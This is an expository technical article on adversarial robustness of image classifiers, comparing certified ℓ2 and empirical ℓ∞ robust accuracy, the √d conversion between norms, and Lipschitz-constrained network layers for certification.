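# Certified ℓ2 robustness and empirical ℓ∞ robustness in image classifiers: how each is obtained and tested, and why few defences achieve both

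## What certified accuracy and empirical robust accuracy measure

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that takes in a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Researchers have been aware since 2013 that someone who knows the network can usually make it return a wrong label by altering a picture so slightly that a person sees no difference. The altered picture is an adversarial example, and the alteration is an adversarial perturbation.

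Defences against adversarial perturbations are either certified or empirical. A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no perturbation below a given size changes the label. An empirical defence is supported only by tests in which strong attacks mostly failed. Each kind has its own accuracy figure, and papers often print the two figures side by side although they measure different things.

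### Images, perturbations and the two norms

A classifier receives an image as a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour channel of each pixel. CIFAR-10, a standard test collection of small photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels, so d is 3,072. ImageNet is much larger and has a thousand classes. Researchers usually crop its photographs to 224 by 224 pixels, so d is 150,528. Image files normally have 256 brightness levels per entry, so researchers write small changes as fractions of 255, with 8/255 meaning a change of eight levels.

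A perturbation δ is another list of d numbers, which the attacker adds to the image. There are two common ways to measure its size:

- the ℓ2 norm, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²), which is the ordinary Euclidean length;
- the ℓ∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|, which is the largest change to any single entry.

The ℓ2 norm limits the overall size of a perturbation, which the attacker can concentrate in a few pixels or spread over many. A perturbation of ℓ2 length 1.0 could change one pixel by 255 levels, ten pixels by 80, a hundred by 25, or a thousand by 8 (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*). The ℓ∞ norm limits the change to each entry separately. At an ℓ∞ size of 8/255, the attacker can change every entry of the image by up to eight levels.

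A norm and a radius together define the threat model, which is the set of perturbations the attacker may use. Researchers usually also assume that the attacker knows the whole network, including its weights. They choose a radius small enough that the image's true label should stay the same throughout the set. In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) concede that this threat model both understates and overstates what real attackers can do, since attackers need not stay within a small ball around the image, and many of them cannot control every entry of the input. They defend it by arguing that a model which fails even this test is unfit for security-critical use.

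### A bound from below and a bound from above

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that the classifier labels correctly. True robust accuracy is the share of test images for which the classifier returns the correct label at every point of the allowed set. The label must be correct as well as stable. A classifier that labels every image "cat" is perfectly stable but has a robust accuracy of only 10% on CIFAR-10.

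Nobody can compute true robust accuracy for a network of useful size. The problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench*, the paper behind a public leaderboard of robust models. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that exact methods had not scaled beyond networks of about 100,000 activations. Researchers can instead find lower and upper bounds on true robust accuracy.

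An attack gives an upper bound on true robust accuracy. It starts from a correctly labelled image and searches the allowed set for a point that the classifier labels wrongly, typically by following the gradient of the network's loss. If it finds such a point, the classifier is not robust at that image. If it finds none, the classifier may be robust there, or the search may have missed one. Empirical robust accuracy counts every image on which the attack failed, so it includes all the truly robust images and possibly some others.

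How much empirical robust accuracy overestimates a model's true robustness depends on the attack. Croce and colleagues point out that a badly chosen step size, or too few steps, can make a model look more robust than it is. Mangal and colleagues conclude that the figure applies only to a particular attack at a particular date. A stronger attack developed later can lower it without any change to the model. This has happened to many defences, and it is the main reason for AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that is now the standard test.

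For each image, a certification method computes a certified radius, a distance within which it can prove that the prediction does not change. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that are classified correctly and have a certified radius of at least r. A sound method never certifies an image wrongly, or, if its proof relies on random sampling, does so only with a small probability that the user sets in advance. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on true robust accuracy. Nearly all methods that scale are incomplete, meaning that they can fail to certify an image even when no adversarial example exists. Certified accuracy therefore misses some robust images, and it can be far below true robust accuracy if the network was not trained for certification.

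For one classifier, one norm and one radius, the two figures bracket the truth. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, state the relation for the ℓ2 norm, and the same reasoning holds for any norm:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy

The order holds image by image. Every image with a valid certificate is truly robust, and every truly robust image survives every attack.

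*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports both measures for BRONet, a network whose architecture limits how far its output can move when the input moves. The medium-sized version was certified and then attacked with AutoAttack at the same ℓ2 radii. On CIFAR-10, at radius 36/255, certified accuracy was 69.9% and accuracy under AutoAttack was 76.1%, so the true robust accuracy lies between those figures. The two figures were 55.3% and 69.7% at 72/255, and 40.4% and 62.6% at 108/255, where the gap reached 22 points. Such a comparison can also reveal errors, because an attack can push accuracy below the certified figure for the same norm and radius only if something is wrong with the proof, its implementation or the comparison.

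### Why the order fails across norms

Suppose a classifier labels 82 of 100 test images correctly, and we also know the true robust count, which is never known in practice. The numbers below are invented.

| Images out of 100 | ℓ2, radius 0.5 | ℓ∞, radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| With a certificate | 60 | 0 |
| Truly robust | 65 | 22 |
| Surviving the attack | 70 | 25 |

Within each column, the certified count is no higher than the surviving count. This order fails for the two numbers that a paper is most likely to print, the certified count in ℓ2 (60) and the surviving count in ℓ∞ (25). The supposed lower bound exceeds the supposed upper bound by 35, so at least 35 images are certified in ℓ2 but misclassified under the ℓ∞ attack.

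The proof and the attack on those 35 images do not contradict each other, because the attack used perturbations outside the range the proof covers. The proof covers every perturbation of ℓ2 length up to 0.5. On an image of CIFAR-10 size, shifting all 3,072 entries by eight levels each, as the attack did, gives a perturbation of ℓ2 length about 1.74 (the factor between the two norms is √d, here about 55). The reverse can also happen. A perturbation of ℓ2 length 0.5 can change a single entry by 127 levels, which the ℓ∞ limit of eight forbids, so an image can withstand the ℓ∞ attack and still have no ℓ2 robustness at this radius.

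Neither set contains the other, so no inequality connects the two figures. A different classifier might have a certified ℓ2 count of 3 and a surviving ℓ∞ count of 55. The certified count would be lower only because of that particular classifier. The two counts would still not give a lower and an upper bound on any single quantity.

The large version of BRONet, from Lai and colleagues, is a real example. On CIFAR-10, it has a clean accuracy of 81.6% and a certified accuracy of 70.6% at ℓ2 radius 36/255. Under an ℓ∞ AutoAttack at 8/255, its accuracy is 21.0%. Even at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, its accuracy is 68.8%, slightly below the certified figure. The certified and empirical results can both be correct because they cover different sets of perturbations.

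### Three differences inside "the gap"

Papers in this field often describe a gap between certified and empirical robustness. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes its defence, HyCAS, as narrowing the "long-standing gap" between ℓ2 certificates and robustness to strong ℓ∞ attacks. The phrase conflates three differences, and a method can reduce one of them without changing the others.

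For one classifier under one threat model, the true robust accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the empirical robust accuracy. A tighter proof or a stronger attack narrows the gap, but the two numbers alone don't show which one is loose. The gap can be small. Lai and colleagues quote an earlier result for a network trained with interval bounds, a way of certifying ℓ∞ robustness directly. Its certified and empirical accuracies at 8/255 are 35.3% and 35.4%, but its clean accuracy is only 48.9%.

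Certified ℓ2 accuracy and empirical ℓ∞ accuracy cover different sets of perturbations, so better proofs or attacks will not bring the two figures together. BRONet falls from 70.6% on the first measure to 21.0% on the second entirely because the norm and radius change, not because an attack replaces a proof. The smaller BRONet scores higher under an ℓ2 attack at 36/255 than its certified accuracy, so comparing attack results under both norms would make the fall steeper.

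Many certificates apply to a classifier built from the trained network, not to the network itself. In randomised smoothing, the user adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, runs a base network f on each, and returns the most frequent label. Cohen and colleagues call this voting procedure g, and their certificate applies only to g. It holds for any f, including one that a simple attack would break. Certified accuracy for g is therefore not a lower bound on the robust accuracy of f, and attacking f does not give an upper bound for g. Certified accuracy should also be compared with the clean accuracy of g, not f. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% at radius 0.5, and the clean accuracy of g was 67%.

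Noise inside the network raises the same problem less visibly. Dhar and colleagues' margin certificate for HyCAS applies to logits (the scores a network gives the classes) averaged over the network's internal noise. A single run uses only one draw of that noise, so it computes a different function, which has no certificate of its own. Averaging logits can also give a different result from taking a vote among labels on the same image. Croce and colleagues observe that the decision of any randomised classifier may vary between runs on the same input, so even the definition of robust accuracy differs from the one used for deterministic classifiers.

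### The usual radii, and how each norm found its use

Certified and empirical robust accuracy both mean little unless the radius is given. The smaller BRONet's accuracy, for example, falls from 69.9% to 40.4% as the radius grows. Papers usually report accuracy at a few standard radii.

| Dataset | ℓ2 radii for certificates | ℓ2 radius for attacks | ℓ∞ radius for attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 36/255, 72/255, 108/255 (Lipschitz networks); 0.25, 0.5, 1.0 and up (smoothing) | 0.5 | 8/255 |
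| ImageNet | 36/255, 72/255, 108/255 (Lipschitz networks); 0.5, 1.0 and up (smoothing) | none on RobustBench | 4/255 |

Radii written as fractions and decimals are on the same scale. A radius of 36/255 is about 0.14, less than a third of 0.5.

The most common certified ℓ2 radius, 36/255, comes from Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*. They wanted an ℓ2 ball with roughly the same volume as an ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255, and used the approximation ε₂ = √(d/π) · ε∞. This gives 36/255 when d = 1,024, the number of pixels in a CIFAR-10 image. But d should count every entry in the image, and there are 3,072 across the three colour channels, which gives about 62.5/255. The radius therefore seems to be based on the number of pixels instead of the number of entries. Certificates at 36/255 are still valid, but the radius should not be treated as the ℓ2 equivalent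 of 2/255. Even if the two balls had equal volume, neither would contain the other.

Researchers adopted ℓ∞ early for attacks. The fast gradient sign method of 2015, one of the first practical attacks, produces an ℓ∞ perturbation by construction, because it moves every entry of the input by the same amount in whichever direction raises the loss. Later attacks work in either norm, but by then researchers were used to ℓ∞. Croce and colleagues describe how it became common to try new ℓ∞ attacks on the same few public models, and they name ℓ∞ as one of the most widely studied threat models.

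Certification also began in ℓ∞. The main results of Wong and colleagues are in that norm, with ℓ2 in an appendix, but their method could not scale to ImageNet. In 2019, smoothing was the only certified defence shown to be feasible there, and Cohen and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions about the base network, the set Gaussian noise certifies is exactly an ℓ2 ball. The other approach that scaled was to bound the network's Lipschitz constant. This normally means limiting how much each layer can stretch Euclidean distances, so the resulting certificates are also in ℓ2. Most certificates use ℓ2 more because of what researchers could prove on large networks than because of any view about what attackers do.

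Leaderboards have kept certified and empirical robust accuracy separate. RobustBench is still the most widely used standardised benchmark of adversarial robustness, according to *VanillaBench* (2026). It has ℓ2 and ℓ∞ rankings, but Croce and colleagues designed both to record only upper bounds on robust accuracy, obtained from attacks. They also exclude any classifier with randomness in its forward pass, including every smoothed classifier regardless of its certificate, because they know of no standard attack that tests such models reliably.

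## Converting a radius from one norm to the other

A proof of robustness in one norm always gives some guarantee in the other, because a perturbation's ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms differ by a factor of at most √d. This factor is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for an ImageNet image, so a guarantee usually loses most of its value when converted to the other norm.

### The inequality and its two extremes

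For any perturbation δ with d entries,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞

For a perturbation δ with d entries, ‖δ‖₂² is the sum of the squared entries. This sum is at least ‖δ‖∞², because it includes the square of the entry with the largest absolute value and no term is negative. It is at most d · ‖δ‖∞², because none of the d terms is larger than that square. Taking square roots gives ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞.

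If a perturbation changes k entries by the same magnitude and leaves the rest alone, its ℓ2 norm is √k times its ℓ∞ norm. The two norms are therefore equal when only one entry changes, and the factor is √d when all d entries change by the same magnitude.

This gives two rules for converting a guarantee:

- A classifier that is robust at ℓ2 radius r is also robust at ℓ∞ radius r/√d.
- A classifier that is robust at ℓ∞ radius ε is also robust at ℓ2 radius ε.

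Neither rule can guarantee a larger radius without extra information about the classifier, because an adversarial example just beyond ℓ2 radius r might change every entry equally, and one just beyond ℓ∞ radius ε might change only one entry.

### What the usual radii are worth

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet (224 by 224) |
|---|---|---|
| √d | 55.4 | 388 |
| ℓ2 radius needed to cover ℓ∞ 2/255 | 0.43 | 3.0 |
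| ℓ2 radius needed to cover ℓ∞ 8/255 | 1.74 | 12.2 |
| ℓ∞ radius covered by ℓ2 36/255 | 0.65/255 | 0.09/255 |
| ℓ∞ radius covered by ℓ2 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 0.33/255 |
| ℓ∞ radius covered by ℓ2 1.0 | 4.6/255 | 0.66/255 |

On ImageNet, even an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 converts to an ℓ∞ radius of less than one brightness level. If the attacker must save the altered picture as an ordinary image file, the converted guarantee covers only the original picture. Covering an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 would take an ℓ2 radius of 12.2. That is a far stronger requirement than ℓ∞ robustness at 8/255, because the classifier would also have to withstand an attacker who turns 49 whole pixels from black to white.

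*Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) uses the conversion to score smoothed classifiers in ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10. It calls the result a lower-bound estimate, since a classifier may be more robust in ℓ∞ than the conversion can prove. The best results that *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) lists for smoothing are 62.6% certified accuracy at 2/255, with 78.8% clean accuracy, and 25.2% at 8/255, with 52.3% clean accuracy. Certified accuracy in ℓ2 is similarly low at the radius that 8/255 requires, about 1.75. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, certified 24% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 1.75, compared with 10% for the original method of Cohen and colleagues. At 16/255, which requires an ℓ2 radius of about 3.5, *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity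 Distance Nets* puts every smoothing method at 10%, the accuracy of random guessing.

So the conversion is usable on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 but poor at 8/255, where the network trained with interval bounds certified 35.3% directly. Changing the noise is unlikely to help, because Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* that a wide class of noise distributions loses the same factor of √d.

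In the other direction, robustness at ℓ∞ 8/255 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 8/255, or 0.031, because an attacker can put the whole ℓ2 perturbation into one colour value. This is a sixteenth of the usual ℓ2 radius of 0.5. A defender can't fix this by aiming for a larger ℓ∞ radius, because guaranteeing ℓ2 0.5 by conversion would require robustness at ℓ∞ 0.5, where an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. Even a radius of 0.27 is too large for a classifier to be both correct and robust on every image, since Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, found CIFAR-10 images of different classes that are only that far apart in ℓ∞.

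### Why neither ball contains the other

The set of all perturbations up to a given size is called a ball, although in ℓ∞ its shape is a cube. For an ℓ2 ball of radius ε₂ and an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε∞, Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p≥1*, give the condition under which neither lies inside the other:

ε∞ < ε₂ < √d · ε∞

If ε₂ is no larger than ε∞, the ℓ2 ball lies inside the cube. If ε₂ is at least √d · ε∞, the ball reaches the cube's corners and so contains all of it. In either case the defender would only have to handle the larger set.

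The usual ℓ2 radii fall between these limits. On CIFAR-10, 0.5 lies between 0.031 and 1.74. On ImageNet, where the standard ℓ∞ attack radius is 4/255, an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 lies between 0.016 and 6.1. Most of the cube is outside the ℓ2 ball. A CIFAR-10 perturbation with each entry chosen at random between −8/255 and 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of about 1.0, twice the usual radius.

Certifying each norm separately shows that a network trained for one can have little or no certified robustness in the other. In *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024) trained one CIFAR-10 network for certified ℓ∞ robustness and another for certified ℓ2 robustness. Their method certified the ℓ∞ network on 36.3% of images at ℓ∞ radius 8/255 and 6.0% at ℓ2 radius 0.5. It certified the ℓ2 network on 0.0% and 56.5% of images at the same radii. These figures are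 only lower bounds on each network's robustness, but they indicate that a defence has to train for both norms to be certified in both.

### Exact distances for a linear classifier

The factor √d covers the worst case among all classifiers with a given radius. A particular classifier may do much better, and for linear classifiers it is easy to calculate by how much. A linear classifier with two classes multiplies each entry of the image x by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and chooses the class by the sign of the total, w·x + b. The score m is the absolute value of this total. A perturbation δ changes the total by w·δ, and an attacker needs a change of size m to bring the total to zero, which is the boundary between the classes.

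In ℓ2, the most efficient perturbation points along w or directly against it. A perturbation of length ε in that direction changes the total by ε‖w‖₂, so the distance to the boundary is

m / ‖w‖₂

In ℓ∞, the attacker can change every entry by ε at once, choosing up or down according to the sign of its weight. The changes then all add up, and the total moves by ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|). The sum in brackets is the ℓ1 norm of the weights, ‖w‖₁, so the distance is

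m / ‖w‖₁

Each entry of the perturbation contributes little, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an account of deep learning theory, points out that the combined effect can exceed the classifier's margin.

The ℓ1 norm appears here because it is the dual of the ℓ∞ norm. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) defines the dual norm of w as the largest value of |w·x| over all x of norm at most 1. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual. Risse and colleagues prove that, for every ℓp norm with p ≥ 1, the distance is m divided by the dual norm of w. For a linear classifier, the ratio of the ℓ2 distance to the ℓ∞ distance is therefore ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ at every image.

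This ratio can be anything from 1 to √d. The table gives four sets of weights on CIFAR-10 for an image exactly 0.5 from the boundary in ℓ2.

| Weights | ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ | ℓ∞ distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| One non-zero weight | 1 | 127.5/255 |
| 100 equal weights, the rest zero | 10 | 12.8/255 |
| Independent Gaussian weights | about 44 | about 2.9/255 |
| All 3,072 weights of equal size | 55.4 | 2.3/255 |

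The average absolute value of a standard Gaussian variable is √(2/π), or about 0.80. A vector of d Gaussian weights therefore has an ℓ1 norm of about 0.80d. Its ℓ2 norm is about √d, so the ratio is about 0.80√d. For such weights, the conversion understates the ℓ∞ radius by about 20%. For a single non-zero weight, it understates the radius by a factor of 55. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) uses the single-weight case in a proof, where classifiers that use only one input entry have equal error under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks of the same radius.

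All four classifiers in the table have the same ℓ2 robustness at this image, so no ℓ2 certificate can distinguish them, however tight it is. Cohen and colleagues show that smoothing certifies the exact ℓ2 distance when the base classifier is linear, so it would return 0.5 for all four, apart from sampling error. A training method that only limits ‖w‖₂ has the same weakness, because ‖w‖₁ can still vary by a factor of up to √d.

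A linear classifier can be robust at both ℓ2 radius 0.5 and ℓ∞ radius 8/255. If an input's ℓ2 distance to the decision boundary is no more than 0.5, the ratio of that distance to the ℓ∞ distance must be below 16. Equal weights would meet this limit only if they covered at most 254 of the 3,072 input entries. A classifier with Gaussian weights would instead need a larger ℓ2 distance, about 1.4.

### What this suggests for networks

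A neural network is roughly linear in a small enough region around most images, so the gradient of the difference between two logits takes the place of w. A ReLU network, which sets negative values to zero between layers, is exactly linear inside each of many regions. Croce and Hein compute distances within a region using the same formula, dividing the difference between two logits by the dual norm of the local weights. The result is exact if the class boundary is closer than the edge of the region. Otherwise, only the distance to the edge is guaranteed.

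Croce and Hein also show that the conversion guarantees a larger radius when the classifier is linear. Suppose a classifier is robust at ℓ1 radius 2 and ℓ∞ radius 2/255 on CIFAR-10. In general, this guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 0.037. If the classifier is linear, the ℓ2 radius is at least 0.125, because a flat decision boundary that misses the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls also misses every line segment joining a point in one to a point in the other. Croce and Hein use this result to train networks to be robust in several norms at once.

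A real network's gradient shows which row of the table it resembles. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) studied the gradients of common networks in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. With standard random initial weights, the ℓ2 norm of a logit's gradient does not depend on d, but its ℓ1 norm grows with √d, as it does for Gaussian weights. They then trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 by several methods. The average ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms of the loss gradient stayed almost exactly proportional, whichever method they used. So in these networks, neither ordinary training nor the defences they tried concentrated the gradient in a few entries, which would have made the conversion very pessimistic.

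Simon-Gabriel and colleagues took this proportionality as a sign that protecting against one norm also protects against others. The results of Jiang and colleagues seem to contradict this, but the two groups used different radii. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues matched each ℓ∞ radius with an ℓ2 radius √d times larger, which would pair 8/255 with 1.74 rather than 0.5. They also tested much smaller attacks, with an ℓ∞ radius of about 1.3/255. Their result therefore gives little reason to expect a network certified at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 to survive attacks at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

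Unlike a linear boundary, a curved one can't be described by a single ratio between ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) constructs points around a parabola that are all at ℓ2 distance 1 from the boundary but at different ℓ∞ distances. According to *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018), one boundary also can't generally be the best in every norm. In its example, the best ℓ∞ boundary can be closer to the data in ℓ2 distance than the best ℓ2 boundary, by a factor on the order of √d.

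In principle, the ℓ1 norm of a smoothed classifier's gradient could replace the worst-case factor. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) tried this, but the computation needed to estimate that norm from noisy samples grows in proportion to d, so its practical method still divides the ℓ2 radius by √d.

### Clipping and image resolution

The formulas above ignore the requirement that every entry of a real image stay between 0 and 1. Attacks normally enforce this by clipping, which sets any value outside the range to the nearest limit. Clipping never makes a perturbation larger in either norm and only reduces the attacker's options, so every converted guarantee remains valid.

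Restricting colour values to [0, 1] does little to narrow the gap between the two norms at the usual radii. Every value can move by 8/255 in at least one direction, so the ℓ∞ ball around any CIFAR-10 image still contains valid images at an ℓ2 distance of 1.74. Since every value can also move by at least 0.5 in one direction, an attacker limited to an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 can still change a single value by the full 0.5.

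Clipping can matter more for a particular classifier, because it may block the direction the attacker wants. Suppose every entry of an image is exactly 0 or 1, and a linear classifier has many small weights with random signs. Clipping then prevents about half of the useful changes, which roughly doubles the ℓ∞ distance to the boundary and increases the ℓ2 distance by a factor of about √2. Photographs have mostly intermediate values, so clipping affects them less.

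A fixed ℓ2 radius converts to a smaller ℓ∞ radius at higher resolution, since √d is proportional to the side length of the image. Going from 32 to 224 pixels per side makes the ℓ∞ radius seven times smaller. But there is no strong reason to keep the ℓ2 radius fixed. If we enlarge an image by copying each pixel into a seven-by-seven block, a perturbation enlarged the same way keeps its ℓ∞ norm, and its ℓ2 norm grows sevenfold. A classifier that first averages each block would have seven times the ℓ2 radius it had on the original image, which exactly cancels the increase in √d.

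Cohen and colleagues note that larger images stay recognisable under stronger noise, and that the radius certified by smoothing grows with the noise level. Certified accuracy, however, has not kept up with this scaling. Salman and colleagues certified 58% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 without extra data, but 17% of ImageNet images at 3.5. Both radii convert to an ℓ∞ radius of 2.3/255. ImageNet also has a hundred times as many classes, so resolution is not the only difference between the datasets.

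Simon-Gabriel and colleagues isolated the effect of resolution by enlarging CIFAR-10 images to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side and training a separate network for each size. With little or no adversarial training, the ℓ1 norm of the gradient grew in proportion to √d, and the larger images were easier to attack. Stronger adversarial training weakened this dependence until it disappeared, but by then clean accuracy had begun to fall. At every size, the networks had about the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability, as if they had first shrunk the images back to 32 pixels. On real photographs with 256 pixels per side, adversarial training gave a better trade-off at full resolution than on smaller copies.

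## Certifying an ℓ2 radius with a Lipschitz-constrained network

For a linear classifier, the ℓ2 distance to the decision boundary is m/‖w‖₂, because the score cannot change faster than ‖w‖₂ per unit of distance. A deep network has no single weight vector. But if we know an upper limit on how fast its logits can change anywhere, dividing by that limit still gives a safe radius. Such a limit is a Lipschitz constant. A function f has Lipschitz constant L if, for any two inputs x and y,

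‖f(x) − f(y)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖₂

The user computes L once for the whole network. Certifying an image then takes one ordinary run of the network and a division. Randomised smoothing can need up to 100,000 runs per image, as Prach, Brau and colleagues point out in *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*. A Lipschitz certificate also has no probability of error, as long as L is correct.

### From a margin to a radius

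The margin is the highest logit minus the second highest. Suppose each logit separately has Lipschitz constant L. A perturbation of length r can lower the top logit by at most Lr and raise the runner-up by at most Lr, so the margin shrinks by at most 2Lr. The label therefore cannot change within a distance of

margin / (2L)

This formula allows for an attacker who moves both logits at full speed at the same time. If L bounds the logit vector as a whole, that is impossible. The vector can move a distance of at most Lr, and lowering one entry by a while raising another by a already uses a distance of √2 · a. So a is at most Lr/√2, the margin shrinks by at most √2 · Lr, and the radius becomes

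margin / (√2 · L)

which is 41% larger. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, give the rule for any ℓp norm. The margin over L is multiplied by 2^((1−p)/p), which is 1/√2 for ℓ2 and approaches 1/2 for ℓ∞.

Suppose a network's logit vector has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and the network scores an image 2.1 for cat, 1.5 for dog and 1.4 for frog, with every other class far lower. The margin is 0.6. The first formula gives a radius of 0.300, so the image counts towards certified accuracy at 72/255 (0.282) but not at 108/255 (0.4235). The second gives 0.4243, which is just enough for 108/255.

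Many certifiers compute a separate constant for each pair of classes. Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, multiply the Lipschitz constant of everything before the final layer by ‖w_i − w_j‖₂, the distance between the final layer's weights for the two classes. In the example, suppose everything before the final layer has constant 1, and the weights for cat are 1.1 from those for dog and 1.4 from those for frog. Dog cannot overtake cat within a distance of 0.6/1.1 ≈ 0.545, and frog cannot within 0.7/1.4 = 0.5. The certified radius is the smaller distance, 0.5, which comes from frog even though dog has the higher score.

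Multiplying every logit by ten does not increase the certified radius, because it multiplies both the margin and L by ten. Training has to produce a large margin while L stays fixed.

### Why constants multiply across layers

If one layer stretches distances by at most K₁ and the next by at most K₂, the two together stretch them by at most K₁K₂. The product of the layers' constants is therefore an upper bound for the whole network. Ten layers, each with a constant of 2, give a bound of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. With a margin of 0.6, this reduces the certified radius from 0.42, for a network with constant 1, to 0.0004, which is about a tenth of one brightness level in one colour channel of one pixel.

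The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is often far larger than the network's true constant. For example, one layer might double the first coordinate and halve the second, and the next might do the reverse. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every input unchanged, so their true constant is 1. The product is exact only when the direction that one layer stretches most is also the one the next layer stretches most.

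Residual blocks cause a similar difficulty. A block computes x + g(x), where g is a small network. If g has Lipschitz constant K, the simplest bound on the block's constant is 1 + K. In their work on ImageNet, Hu and colleagues observe that this bound is tight only if x and g(x) point in the same direction, which is unlikely in high dimensions. They designed LiResNet, whose residual branch is a single convolution with no activation. The identity and the convolution then merge into one linear map, whose norm they can estimate directly. Attention, the main component of transformers, is a worse problem because its standard form is not Lipschitz. Hu and colleagues tried several Lipschitz replacements and found none competitive with LiResNet.

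### Building layers with a constant of 1

If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the network. Researchers have found several ways to guarantee this bound for each layer during training.

Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm, which is its largest singular value and the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. This caps the matrix's Lipschitz constant at 1, but the matrix then shrinks signals in directions with smaller singular values. For example, singular values of 4 and 1 become 1 and 0.25. Ten such layers with their directions aligned shrink a signal in the second direction by a factor of about a million. The gradients that train the early layers shrink in the same way.

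An orthogonal matrix avoids this loss because it preserves the length of every vector. All its singular values are 1, and a product of orthogonal matrices is again orthogonal, so the product bound is exact for the linear parts of the network. The difficulty is that gradient descent does not keep a matrix orthogonal. Most methods therefore train an unconstrained matrix and convert it into an orthogonal one at every step:

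- The Cayley transform takes a skew-symmetric matrix A (one whose transpose is −A) and computes (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.
- Skew orthogonal convolution (SOC) takes the exponential of a skew-symmetric convolution, computed as the sum of a series.
- Layer-wise orthogonal training (LOT) takes any matrix V and computes V(VᵀV)^(−1/2), using an iterative method for the inverse square root.

A convolution applies the same small kernel across the whole image, so it corresponds to a very large matrix that is impractical to invert. Cayley and LOT convolutions avoid inverting it by using the Fourier transform. If the image wraps around at its edges, the transform splits the convolution into one small matrix per frequency, and the layer is orthogonal if each of these matrices is orthogonal.

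Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, showed that spectral normalisation, orthogonal layers and several other methods satisfy the same condition. For a weight matrix W, each method finds a diagonal matrix T such that T − WᵀW has no negative eigenvalue. The linear layer W T^(−1/2) x + b then has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Setting T to ‖W‖₂² times the identity gives spectral normalisation. Setting each diagonal entry of T to the sum of the absolute values in the matching row of WᵀW gives the Almost-Orthogonal Layer (AOL), which needs no iteration and tends to become nearly orthogonal during training.

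The same condition also yields a residual layer:

h(x) = x − 2W T⁻¹ σ(Wᵀx + b)

where σ is the ReLU activation. The proof is short. For two inputs x and y, let u be the difference between their values of Wᵀx + b, and let s be the difference after the ReLU. Each entry of s lies between 0 and the matching entry of u, so s_k² ≤ s_k u_k. Expanding the square and using the condition on T gives

‖h(x) − h(y)‖² ≤ ‖x − y‖² − 4 Σ (s_k u_k − s_k²) / T_k

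and no term in the sum is negative, so h never increases a distance. Araujo and colleagues called their version the SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL), after semidefinite programming, the branch of optimisation from which the condition comes. SLL extends AOL's choice of T with a trainable positive number q_i for each row, so T_i is the sum over j of |WᵀW|_ij · q_j/q_i.

| Layer | Guarantee | Main cost |
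|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation | Constant of at most 1, if the norm is not underestimated | Estimating the norm; loss of signal in other directions |
| Cayley | Orthogonal | A matrix inverse for every frequency at each training step |
| SOC | Orthogonal, up to the error from cutting off the series | About 5 convolutions per layer in training and 12 afterwards |
| LOT | Orthogonal, up to the error of the iteration | 10 rounds of matrix products for every frequency |
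| AOL | Constant of at most 1 | Computing WᵀW at each training step; not exactly orthogonal |
| SLL | Constant of at most 1 for the whole block, including the ReLU | Computing WᵀW, and two convolutions per layer |

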